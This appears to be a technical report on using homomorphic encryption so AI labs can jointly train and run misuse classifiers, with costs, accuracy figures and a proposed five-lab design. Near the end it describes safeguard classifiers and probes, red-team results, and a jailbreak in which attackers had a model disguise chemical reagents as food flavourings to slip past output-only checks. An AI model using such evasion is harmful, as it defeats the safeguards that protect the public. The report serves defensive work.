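Sav and colleagues also found a way to compute on the message during each refresh. In the earlier example, the message was 65, the masks added up to 47, and everyone saw 18. Suppose the next step is to double the message. The parties can double the visible 18 to get 36 and double the masks to get 94, and the refreshed ciphertext then contains 130. The same method works for any linear operation, including rotations, which would otherwise take a lot of computation.

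The weights stay encrypted after training. To classify something, a user encrypts it under the shared key, and the parties run it through the encrypted network. A key switch then re-encrypts the scores under the user's own key, so only that user can read them.

Sav and colleagues compared POSEIDON with less private ways of training the same network. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and divided it evenly among ten parties.

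| Training on MNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All data in one place, ordinary functions | 92.1% |
| All data in one place, polynomials | 91.3% |
| Data split among ten parties, polynomials, no encryption | 90.6% |
| POSEIDON | 89.9% |
| One party alone | 87.8% |

The polynomials, the splitting of the data and the encryption each lowered accuracy by 0.7 or 0.8 points. Sav and colleagues expect more training to narrow the gap. The choice of function to approximate can matter more than any of these three factors. In a separate test with three parties and a wider network, POSEIDON reached 92.5% with one function and 96.2% with another.

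The gain over training alone was only 2.1 points. This is partly because Sav and colleagues divided the images at random, so each party's tenth looked much like the whole. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, which they divided among 50 parties. Training together gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for one party alone and 43.6% for pooled data. But they got that result by simulating POSEIDON in ordinary software, without encryption.

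They also chose the step size and other settings by trying several values on unencrypted data, which labs could not do with their combined logs. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) offer a way to choose such settings without looking at the data and prove that training still converges when polynomials replace the original functions.

The parties also cannot tell when an encrypted model has stopped improving, or whether one party's poor data are making it worse, as Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*. POSEIDON simply stops after a fixed number of passes through the data.

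Yıldırım and colleagues propose occasionally decrypting a copy of the model, after adding enough random noise to obscure individual records, while training continues on the encrypted original without the noise. On a set of handwritten characters, the final test loss was 1.09, compared with 2.37 when noise was added to every update (lower is better). Each noisy copy still reveals a little about the training data, so the parties can't decrypt copies too often.

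*HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) calls POSEIDON impractical because full encryption is so slow. HADES instead trains two networks side by side, an encrypted one on the most sensitive features and an unencrypted one on the rest, and takes a weighted average of their scores. It matched the accuracy of ordinary federated learning. To use this method for a misuse classifier, the labs would have to decide which of a backbone's features reveal little about a user's text. It is not obvious how they would do that, since each feature depends on the whole text.

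### Fine-tuning a transformer on encrypted data

In POSEIDON, the parties train small networks from scratch. A modern text classifier starts from a pretrained transformer, and if training a head on top is not enough, the layers inside the transformer must be adapted too. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training low-rank adapters and a head in a small transformer on encrypted text.

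The hardest part of a transformer to encrypt is attention, the step that decides how much each word should draw on every other word. It normally applies softmax to the similarity between two lists of numbers, $q$ for one word and $k$ for the other. Softmax needs exponentials, a division and, for numerical stability, a maximum. Following earlier work by Rho and colleagues, FELID uses a function of the distance between the lists instead:

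$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k\rVert^2}{2c}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. There is no division by an encrypted number and no maximum. The exponent is never positive, so the result always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to approximate with a polynomial. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler curve that falls to exactly zero beyond a certain distance. For other functions inside the network, they use a form of bootstrapping that refreshes a ciphertext and applies the function in the same operation.

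On three standard language tasks, the version with the exponential averaged 0.750 without encryption and 0.746 with it. The version with the simpler curve fell from 0.755 to 0.736, mostly because its score on judging how similar two sentences are fell from 0.827 to 0.782. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of encryption as minimal, which seems fair for the first version but less so for the second.

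FELID trains an adapter for a single client, which owns all the data and holds the entire secret key, so it could decrypt the trained adapter at any time. A server that can read the original backbone does the computing. Arithmetic on ciphertexts works the same way under a shared key, so several labs could in principle encrypt their logs for such a server, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Their transformer has only two layers, while RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, has twelve. A single training step on 16 examples took about eleven minutes.

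### Merging the labs' models once

In HE-OFT, Kanpak and colleagues have each participant train alone. They use encryption only afterwards, to protect the merging of the results and the later use of the classifier.

The participants first agree on a list of classes, a public backbone and public starting weights for the head, $\theta_0$. Everyone has to run the same backbone, so a lab could use its best internal model only by sharing it with its rivals. Each participant $j$ then trains an adapter, which it keeps private, and a head, $h_j$. It computes the displacement $\Delta_j = h_j - \theta_0$, which is the change in each of the head's weights during training.

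The merged head is the starting head plus a weighted average of these displacements. For class $c$,

$$\theta^{*}_{c} = \theta_{0,c} + \frac{\sum_j n_{j,c}\,\Delta_{j,c}}{\sum_j n_{j,c}},$$

where $n_{j,c}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ that participant $j$ has. Suppose lab A has 30 examples of fraud, and its training raised one of the fraud weights by 0.4. Lab B has 10 examples and raised the weight by 0.8. Lab C has none and lowered it by 0.6, because a model that never sees fraud in training learns to give fraud a low score. The formula gives (30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8) / 40 = 0.5 and ignores lab C. A plain average would give 0.2, pulled down by the one lab that knows nothing about fraud.

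An earlier version of HE-OFT used a plain average, with heads that started from random weights. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 classes, its accuracy was 0.669 when the participants had fairly similar data and 0.378 when each had only a few of the classes. A model trained on the pooled data reached 0.887.

Each participant multiplies its displacement by its counts before encrypting it, so the server gets the numerator by adding ciphertexts. The denominator is harder because the total counts have to stay secret. If they were revealed, all the participants but one could together subtract their own counts and learn how many examples of each class the last one has. A lab might not want its rivals to know how many weapons cases it has found.

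The server therefore has to divide by an encrypted number. Newton's method can do this with multiplication and subtraction. It starts with a guess $y$ for $1/a$ and repeatedly replaces it with $y(2 - ay)$. For $a = 0.25$ and a first guess of 1, the results are 1.75, 2.73, 3.60, 3.96 and 4.00.

Methods like this work only within a fixed range. Kanpak and colleagues set theirs to cover classes that make up more than 1/64 of all examples, and the gravest kinds of misuse could easily be rarer than that. A wider range solves the problem but requires more levels, which the server uses only once, during the merge. If no participant had an example of a class, the server would divide by zero. To prevent this, the labs would have to publish a list of the classes they cover or add an encrypted comparison to check for zeros.

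#### Choosing which features the head uses

The participants can put a shared head on the bare backbone, or each can put it on the backbone with its own adapter. The bare backbone gives everyone the same classifier. The adapters give each participant features suited to its own data, but a shared head may fit those features less well. Kanpak and colleagues have the participants prepare a merged head for each arrangement and test both under encryption on examples they held out from training.

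A simple vote was a poor way to choose whether to use adapters. Each participant's held-back examples come only from the classes it has, and its own adapter does well on those. Testing on these examples overstated the accuracy with adapters by 0.28 on average, and the adapters won every vote, even where they were much worse.

HE-OFT instead estimates the accuracy on each class and weights it by that class's share of everyone's data. With adapters, accuracy counts as zero for any class a participant has never seen. The group decrypts only the name of the winning arrangement. This rule picked the better arrangement in 12 of the 15 main test runs.

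#### Answering a query

To classify a message, a participant runs the backbone on it, encrypts the features and sends them to the server. The server multiplies them by the encrypted head to get a score for each class and compares the scores in pairs, like a knockout tournament, so 100 classes take seven rounds. The participant then receives the number of the winning class through a key switch.

The scores stay encrypted because a participant that could read them could recover the head's weights. Each score is a weighted sum of 768 features plus a constant, so the participant could send 769 feature vectors of its choice and solve for all the weights. A lab that received only a label would learn that the classifier had chosen "fraud" but not how confident it was, so the lab could not set its own threshold for blocking a user.

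This way of answering queries is also why the participants share only a head. If they encrypted an adapter inside the backbone instead, every layer after it would have to run on encrypted numbers, as in FELID.

#### How accurate the merged classifier is

Kanpak and colleagues tested HE-OFT on four text tasks with RoBERTa-base as the backbone, and on CIFAR-100 with an image model. They divided each dataset very unevenly among ten participants, so that most had many examples of a few classes and almost none of the others. They averaged the results over three random repetitions.

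| Task (number of classes) | One participant alone | Shared head, bare backbone | Shared head, own adapters | Merged model that everyone can read | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (4) | 0.475 | 0.649 | 0.479 | 0.739 | 0.921 |
| TREC (6) | 0.400 | 0.607 | 0.429 | 0.711 | 0.967 |
| DBpedia (14) | 0.451 | 0.789 | 0.754 | 0.925 | 0.988 |
| Banking77 (77) | 0.249 | 0.206 | 0.686 | 0.760 | 0.923 |
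| CIFAR-100 (100) | 0.197 | 0.748 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.893 |

In the AG-News task, the classifier sorts news stories by topic. A participant training alone reaches an accuracy of only 0.475 because it has very few examples of some topics and misclassifies most stories on those topics. The merged head draws on the participants that have examples of each topic, which raises accuracy to 0.649.

The next increase, to 0.739, comes from also merging the adapters and letting everyone read the result. The adapters make the backbone's features suit the task better, whereas the shared head alone has to work with the features of the bare backbone. The largest gap, from 0.739 to 0.921, remains even when nothing is secret, because it comes from training on ten lopsided datasets and merging only once, with no later rounds to correct the errors.

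The encryption causes none of these gaps. Kanpak and colleagues ran 32 AG-News queries under encryption, and every answer matched the same classifier's answer without encryption.

The AG-News average combines very different results. The shared head's accuracy was 0.809 and 0.736 in two repetitions but 0.402 in the third, where the random division left three participants with too little data to train at all. HE-OFT switched to the adapters in that repetition, so the accuracy it would deliver averages about 0.67 across the three.

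On Banking77, the shared head on the bare backbone scored 0.206, worse than one participant alone, although every class had at least one participant with examples. The backbone's features do not separate 77 similar kinds of question well enough for a linear head. Adding adapters raised the accuracy to 0.686. A misuse classifier could have the same problem if it had to distinguish a security researcher's questions from an attacker's, for example. A larger and newer backbone would probably help.

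How much the labs would gain depends on how different their logs are. HE-OFT's accuracy on DBpedia rose from 0.789 to 0.970 when the participants had much more similar data, but a participant that already has most of the classes also needs less help. POSEIDON gained 2.1 points with evenly divided data, while HE-OFT gained much more with very uneven data. The labs' logs are probably between these extremes, since all of the labs see fraud but perhaps only one or two have seen a particular kind of weapons request.

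There would also be fewer than ten labs. The closest test had five participants and used CIFAR-10, a simple set of photographs in ten classes. HE-OFT scored 0.949 in that test, compared with 0.384 for one participant alone.

In all these tests, the participants differed in how often they saw each class, but the examples of a class looked the same for all of them. Fraud in one lab's logs may look different from fraud in another's, because the labs' products and their models' answers differ. Kanpak and colleagues did not test whether a single merge still works in that case.

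## How much computing and network traffic does it take?

A group of labs would need computing and network traffic to set up the shared keys, train or merge the classifier, evaluate it, and then classify messages. They would do the first three steps once per classifier and the fourth for every message. Kanpak and colleagues published figures for all four steps in HE-OFT, where the participants train separately and merge their classifier heads once.

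| Bill | Test | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | ten parties | 46 s for the bootstrapping keys | 344 MiB per party, plus 8.70 GiB for the bootstrapping keys |
| Merging the heads | ten parties | 4.21 s for the encrypted division | 12 to 44 MiB per party |
| Testing whether to use adapters | five parties, four classes | 400 s | 3.4 GiB in total |
| Labelling one message | ten parties, four classes | 443 s | 13.5 MiB in total |

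A MiB is about a million bytes and a GiB about a billion. The times were measured on a single processor core. The last requirement would almost disappear if the labs agreed to decrypt the finished classifier.

### What drives the cost

Computing with CKKS takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as computing on ordinary numbers, according to *Dataflow-Oriented Classification and Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* (Nozaki, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). This is partly because the ciphertexts are large. In HE-OFT's merging step, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 32,768 coefficients each, and the software stores every coefficient as eight remainders of eight bytes. The ciphertext therefore takes up 4 MiB and holds 16,384 numbers, which would fit in 64 KiB as ordinary 32-bit values.

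The rest comes from the operations themselves. The server spends about 70% of the running time applying evaluation keys, which it has to do after every rotation and every multiplication of two ciphertexts.

Adding levels increases both computing and traffic, because each level adds another remainder to every coefficient and many levels require a larger ring. In HE-OFT, multiplying two ciphertexts took 39 ms with 16,384 coefficients, 83 ms with 32,768 and 175 ms with 65,536. The traffic per label also doubles each time the ring size doubles.

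An alternative to having many levels is to refresh often, but refreshes also use a lot of resources. One bootstrapping operation took about 23 seconds on one core, roughly 130 times as long as a multiplication in a ring of the same size. A collective refresh takes much less computing. Sav and colleagues measured one in POSEIDON at 0.09 seconds and 6.5 MB of traffic among ten parties, in a ring of only 8,192 coefficients.

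For three to five labs, the number of parties affects computing and traffic far less than the number of classes and the choice of what to encrypt. The server's multiplication took 38.4 milliseconds with five parties and 39.2 with twenty, because the ciphertexts don't get larger. Each party's setup traffic also stays at 344 MiB. Only the steps that use the key shares grow with the number of parties, and each additional party adds 0.5 MiB to the traffic for a label.

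### Setup

Each party sends 344 MiB, made up of 238 MiB for rotation keys, 102 MiB for the relinearisation key and 4.25 MiB for the public key. The bootstrapping keys are much larger, at 8.70 GiB, but would cross a one-gigabit-per-second link in little more than a minute.

The bootstrapping keys also reduce total traffic from about the sixth query onwards. Without them, the parties would have to refresh ciphertexts together while answering each query, which takes about 1.6 GiB of traffic per label with a hundred classes.

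POSEIDON's setup was similar in size. For ten parties and a small network, it took 18 seconds and about 3.8 GB, most of it for rotation keys.

### Training

In 2020, Sav and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the MNIST digits with ten parties in 5,283 seconds, or about an hour and a half. They extrapolated a training time of 175 hours for the CIFAR-10 photographs with fifty parties, and estimated 1,404 hours, or 58 days, for CIFAR-100. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from ordinary processors of that period, but the way training time grows is still useful.

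Training time grew linearly with the number of examples and layers, but only logarithmically with the number of features and neurons per layer. When each party had 200 examples, going from 3 parties to 24 hardly changed the training time. When the total amount of data was fixed, adding parties shortened training because they worked in parallel.

The test network had shorter delays than a real one would, averaging 0.17 milliseconds, which is typical of machines in the same building. Labs in different cities might have delays of tens of milliseconds, and training would have to wait that long at each collective refresh.

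#### Small networks on a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips labs use to train their models, have since made encrypted training much faster. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) reported training a small network on MNIST images reduced to 196 pixels. A hundred updates took 14,268 seconds on an ordinary processor and 293 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Both runs produced exactly the same weights.

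The complete run on the GPU made ten passes over 4,800 images in 2,967 seconds. The resulting network was 90.35% accurate, compared with 90.41% for a network trained the same way without encryption. One person held the whole key, whereas labs sharing a key would first have to generate the evaluation keys together.

The 49-fold gain is relative to Mihara's own processor code, so it might be smaller against a better-optimised version. Training time also depends on the training schedule. In Mihara's earlier runs on the processor, training with batches of 48 images needed 4,000 refreshes and took 41 hours, while batches of 64 needed 1,500 refreshes and took 20 hours, with practically the same accuracy. The larger batches required fewer updates and filled all the positions reserved for images. The smaller ones left gaps, and masking those gaps can use up an extra level.

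#### A transformer on a GPU

Adapting a transformer takes far more computing. In FELID, Zhang and colleagues needed 650.6 seconds for one training step on 16 texts, using a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The step included 919 refreshes, which took 407 of those seconds. The best earlier method took 5,238 seconds when they ran it on the same GPU. These measurements also used a single key.

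At FELID's rate, one pass over 100,000 labelled messages would take

$$\frac{100{,}000}{16} \times 650.6\ \text{s} \approx 4.07\ \text{million seconds} \approx 47\ \text{days}.$$

This estimate assumes FELID's two-layer transformer, texts of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), one H200 running continuously, and no slowdown from using a shared key. Training for five passes, as Zhang and colleagues did, would take about 235 days. If the time grows in proportion to the number of layers, a twelve-layer model such as RoBERTa-base would take about six times as long.

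Labs could divide each batch among many GPUs to shorten the wait. The 47 days equal about 1,130 GPU-hours, which is very little for a large AI developer. Even five passes with twelve layers would take roughly 34,000 GPU-hours. The bigger obstacle is that the backbone a lab would want may have billions of parameters, while RoBERTa-base has about 125 million.

Keeping the backbone out of the encrypted computation saves much more computing time than better hardware. FELID took 41 seconds per example, while Mihara's small network, with 196 inputs, took 0.06 seconds on a cheaper GPU. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take under two hours. A classifier head on 4,096 features would be slower than Mihara's network but probably still far faster than a transformer.

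#### Merging finished heads

HE-OFT avoids nearly all of this overhead because the participants train on unencrypted data. The main encrypted step, dividing by the total number of examples in each class, took 3.16 seconds with five parties, 4.21 with ten and 6.30 with twenty. The time rises with the number of parties because the division includes two collective refreshes.

Each participant uploads two copies of its head, one with adapters and one without, and one ciphertext with its class counts. With 768 features and up to 21 classes, the upload is three ciphertexts, or 12 MiB. With the same number of features and 100 classes, it is 11 ciphertexts, or 44 MiB. The head described earlier, with 4,096 features and ten classes, would need seven ciphertexts, or 28 MiB. At this size, encryption takes negligible resources compared with the training itself.

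### Evaluation

Testing the merged classifier takes much more computation than producing it. To choose between the two arrangements, the server has to check whether the correct class received the highest score for each held-back example, and each comparison uses many levels.

| Parties | Classes | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 400 s | 3.4 GiB |
| 5 | 100 | 17.5 min | not given |
| 20 | 100 | 7,111 s | 145.4 GiB |

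Kanpak and colleagues measured this step with collective refreshes, which accounted for 99.8% of the traffic in the largest test. Their design calls for the server to use bootstrapping instead, which would need less traffic but more time. If bootstrapping made the test thirteen times slower, as it did for the comparisons in a query, the smallest case would take about an hour and a half on one core and the largest about 26 hours. Even 26 hours is tolerable, because the labs would do this once for each new classifier.

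### Each later query

How long a query takes depends mostly on whether the lab receives scores or only a label. For a classifier with four classes, HE-OFT can return encrypted scores in 2.6 seconds on one core, while a label takes 443 seconds.

Computing the scores takes one multiplication of ciphertexts, plus rotations and additions, and needs no refresh. To produce a label, the server must also run the knockout tournament that finds the highest score. Each round of the tournament adds about ten refreshes because comparisons use many levels.

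| Classes | Rounds | Refreshes | One core (measured) | With a GPU (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 19 | 443 s | 56 s |
| 14 | 4 | 39 | 919 s | 118 s |
| 100 | 7 | 69 | 1,713 s | 255 s |

Refreshes take 94% to 97% of the time on one core. The number of features has little effect on the computation because the comparisons use only the scores. Going from 768 to 4,096 features changed the computation per query by at most 4.3%.

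To project the GPU times, Kanpak and colleagues timed a single refresh at 2.28 seconds on an H100, another Nvidia data-centre GPU. They assumed that all other work would stay on the processor, which gives 19 × 2.28 + 12.8 = 56.1 seconds for four classes. They found no GPU library that can refresh ciphertexts under collectively generated keys, so nobody can run the projected system yet.

#### A million messages a day

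Suppose the labs want labels for a million messages a day. At 56.1 seconds each, they would need

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 56.1\ \text{s}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 650$$

machines. If the classifier returned scores, the projected time would be 0.7 seconds per message, and about eight machines would be enough. Both figures assume four classes, one H100 per machine, one message at a time on each machine, and a steady flow of messages day and night. A ten-class misuse classifier would need four rounds of comparisons, as in the 14-class test, and therefore about 1,370 machines for labels.

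The estimate for labels may be much too high for reviewing logs in bulk. Four scores occupy only a tiny part of a ciphertext with 16,384 slots, so the server could in principle put the scores of many messages into one ciphertext, compare them all at once and share the refreshes among them. HE-OFT does not test this, but it cites NEXUS, a single-key system that spreads the computation for a similar comparison over 32 inputs.

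Faster refreshes would help too. Mihara measured 0.47 seconds for one refresh on the RTX 4090, and FELID's refreshes averaged 0.44 seconds. If HE-OFT could refresh in 0.45 seconds, a label would take about 21 seconds, and the labs would need about 250 machines. But the three systems use different settings, so the faster times may not carry over to HE-OFT.

Batching would not make an individual label arrive any sooner. A label that takes 56 seconds is too slow to block most answers before the user sees them, so it would be more useful for later review. A lab could also send the shared classifier only the messages that its own filter finds suspicious. If those were 1% of a million messages, seven machines could label them.

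If the server did its own bootstrapping, the network could easily carry the traffic. With five parties, labeling a message takes 11 MiB of traffic, so a million messages a day would need an average of about 1.1 gigabits per second. Using collective refreshes instead would cut the time for the comparisons in a four-class query from 401 seconds to 31 on one core. But all the labs would have to stay online, and with a hundred classes, a million messages a day would need about 160 gigabits per second.

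#### Encrypting the backbone as well

All these query times assume that the lab runs the backbone unencrypted on its own machines. Experiments with text generation give an idea of how long an encrypted backbone would take. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on encrypted text with one H100. The model took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each token. Nearly three-quarters of the time per token went to 1,072 refreshes of 0.37 seconds each.

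*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) got the time per token below 100 seconds for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Its server has an easier task because it does not choose the next token under encryption. Both systems use a single key and leave the model's weights unencrypted. The time for processing the prompt is the closer comparison for a misuse classifier, which has to read a whole message before labeling it. More than an hour per message would rule out routine use.

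### What faster hardware could change

Better use of existing GPUs could still speed up the computation somewhat. Nozaki and colleagues compared four ways of organising the work with evaluation keys and found that the fastest could be up to 1.98 times as fast as another on the same GPU. The fastest way depended on the ring size and the number of levels. One common method needs about 5 MB of working memory with 32,768 coefficients and ten levels, which fits in a GPU's fast cache. With 65,536 coefficients and fifty levels, it needs about 100 MB, which exceeds the cache of many GPUs.

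Engineers have also designed chips for homomorphic encryption. Memory is a central problem for these chips too. One design, BTS, needs 512 MB on the chip itself. MAD, which Nozaki and colleagues also discuss, needs less memory because it processes ciphertexts in pieces, but the evidence for it comes from simulations. All the training and query times above come from ordinary processors and GPUs, so they don't measure how much a dedicated chip would save the labs.

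A chip that accelerated only refreshes would give only a limited speedup. Even if it did that step ten times as fast as the H100, producing HE-OFT's four-class label would still take about 17 seconds, because the processor would still have 12.8 seconds of other work to do.

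## What could AI labs build with it for detecting misuse?

Merging separately trained classifier heads needs the least encrypted computation of the training methods described so far. Five labs could use it to build a classifier with four classes: cyberattack, biological harm, fraud, and none of these. The design below adapts HE-OFT to that task. Its example counts are invented because labs don't publish theirs.

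### A design for five labs

The labs would first have to agree on what each label means, which may take longer than setting up the encryption. In describing the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Prohibited use" covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use" includes installing patches. Prohibited use clearly belongs in the cyberattack class, but the label for penetration testing depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and the conversation may show neither.

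Some of these definitions also change over time. Anthropic treats searching for software vulnerabilities as high-risk only when other widely available models would not easily find them. The same request could therefore change category as competitors' models improve, and the labs would have to relabel their old examples.

Fraud is hard to separate from cyberattacks. Anthropic counts phishing that delivers malware as a prohibited cyber use but leaves scams without malware outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. If another lab filed all phishing under fraud, the two labs would train their heads with opposite labels for nearly identical messages.

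The labs also need a rule for misuse that fits none of the three harmful classes. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations and surveillance. If the labs labeled such cases "none", the head would learn to classify them as harmless. The labs could instead leave these cases out or add a class for other misuse.

Next, the labs choose a public backbone that can read a prompt and its answer together. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked the two separately, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. For example, they had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the prompt. RoBERTa-base, the text backbone in HE-OFT, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the labs would probably want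 a newer backbone that can read a long conversation.

Each lab then trains a head on cases that its reviewers have confirmed, plus ordinary messages for the "none" class. It may not be able to use every case it detects. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, describes an arrangement in which business customers keep their logs in their own cloud under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems flag misuse. Suppose the five labs end up with these examples:

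| Lab | Cyberattack | Biological harm | Fraud | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 30 | 300 | 800 |
| B | 250 | 0 | 500 | 800 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 60 | 1,400 | 2,600 |

Each lab encrypts its head and class counts and uploads them once. In the merged head, lab A's training determines half of the change in the biology weights, lab C's a third and lab E's a sixth. Labs B and D don't influence those weights but still get a classifier that can recognise biological misuse. The other labs learn how many examples each lab used in total, because Kanpak and colleagues make that number public, but not how many were in each class.

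The biology class is too small for HE-OFT as Kanpak and colleagues built it. It makes up 1.2% of the 4,860 training examples, and the encrypted division works only for classes above 1/64, or about 1.6%. The labs could widen the division's range or use fewer harmless messages, which are labeled "none". With 60 biology examples, the training set would have to stay below 3,840, so it could include fewer than 1,580 harmless messages instead of 2,600. But a head trained on fewer harmless messages will probably raise more false alarms.

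#### Testing and retraining

Before training, each lab sets some cases aside for the encrypted test. It should split its cases by operation rather than by message, because messages from one operation often resemble each other closely, and a random split would test the head on near copies of its training examples.

Even a careful test would give only a rough estimate of the detection rate for the rarest class. If the labs set aside 6 of the 60 biology cases and the classifier caught all of them, they still could not rule out a detection rate as low as 61%, because a classifier with that rate would catch six in a row about 5% of the time. If they set aside 20 cases and it caught them all, that lower limit would rise to 86%, but only 40 cases would remain for training.

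Offenders change their methods, so the labs would need to retrain the classifier, perhaps every few months. They can keep the same encryption keys and repeat only the training, the merge and the test. Each lab can start from the previous head and train on new cases only if the labs decrypted that head, because HE-OFT's local training needs readable weights. Otherwise, every lab would have to go back to the public starting weights and train on all the cases it still has. But each decrypted version gives rivals another snapshot to compare with the last one.

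### How labs build misuse classifiers now

A shared classifier would have to improve on what the labs already run. Anthropic says it uses Claude models, prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, alongside human reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues give much more detail about the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

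That system starts with a probe, a small linear classifier that reads the numbers inside Claude, called activations, as Claude writes an answer. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

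$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to Haiku, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. They also paid people to attack this system and its predecessors:

| System | Computing, relative to the oldest | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
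|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The figure for the newest system is based on only one such attack in about 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the two systems above it in the table is uncertain. The savings in computing are much clearer.

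Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and the new designs still did not fully solve the problems with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

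OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics. For biological risks, the first stage checks only whether content is about biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the biology-related content.

User logs play a fairly small part in training these systems. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what is and isn't allowed in an area such as chemical weapons, and uses language models to generate training examples from it. Real traffic serves mainly for measurement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai to estimate how much computation the classifiers would need. Google's harmless examples include both synthetic prompts and real user traffic with personal information removed. Anthropic's threat investigators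 say they use what they learn from real cases to strengthen its safeguards, but they do not say whether the cases become training data.

### Why the labs cannot merge their probes

A probe is a linear classifier, like the head in HE-OFT, but its weights are meaningful only in combination with the model whose activations it reads. The labs therefore can't simply merge the probes they already have.

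Suppose two labs have models with two activations each. In lab A's model, the first activation is 1 for malware and the second is 1 for recipes. In lab B's model, it is the other way round. A good malware probe has the weights (1, 0) at lab A and (0, 1) at lab B. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), which scores both malware and recipes 0.5 in both models. The merged probe can't distinguish malware from recipes, with or without encryption. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and two labs' models may have different numbers of them. A lab's next model will also arrange its activations differently, so the lab has to train a new probe for it.

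A public backbone avoids the problem because it gives every lab the same features for the same text, but each lab has to run it in addition to its own model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate four-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 8 billion. By the same rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, RoBERTa-base would take about 250 million. That is over 600 times as much as the probe but less than half a percent of what the 27-billion-parameter model needs. A four-billion-parameter backbone would add about 15%, unless the lab used it only on traffic its probe had already flagged.

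The labs could also use the shared classifier without running it on live traffic. Each lab would have the classifier score a large collection of texts and then train its own probe on those scores. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar inside Anthropic, training a probe on scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4. That probe performed about as well as one trained on the original labels.

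### Screening live traffic or reviewing flagged cases

The main choice for the five labs is whether to decrypt the finished classifier. If they do, each lab can run its copy on all its traffic, combine the scores with those from its own probe, and set the score at which it blocks an answer. Anthropic uses such a threshold to create what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless to let fewer dangerous ones through. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

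Decrypting the classifier gives up some protection, because its weights can reveal something about the logs. In the five-lab design, this is most obvious when only one lab has examples of a class. If only lab A had biology cases, the merged biology weights would be lab A's own, and every rival could read them. The labs could reduce this risk by leaving out any class that fewer than three of them have seen.

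If the classifier stays encrypted, it is too slow for live screening and could only review cases that a lab's own systems had already flagged. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, a million queries a day would produce 500 such cases. One machine could label them in under eight hours at HE-OFT's projected 56 seconds per label. The labels could help a lab with little experience of biological misuse, for example, by showing its reviewers that a flagged conversation resembles cases that other labs have confirmed.

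But the encrypted classifier would check only messages that the lab's own filter had already flagged. The other labs' experience would be most valuable for catching the misuse that this filter misses. The labs could also send a random sample of unflagged messages, but serious misuse is so rare that a small sample would probably contain none.

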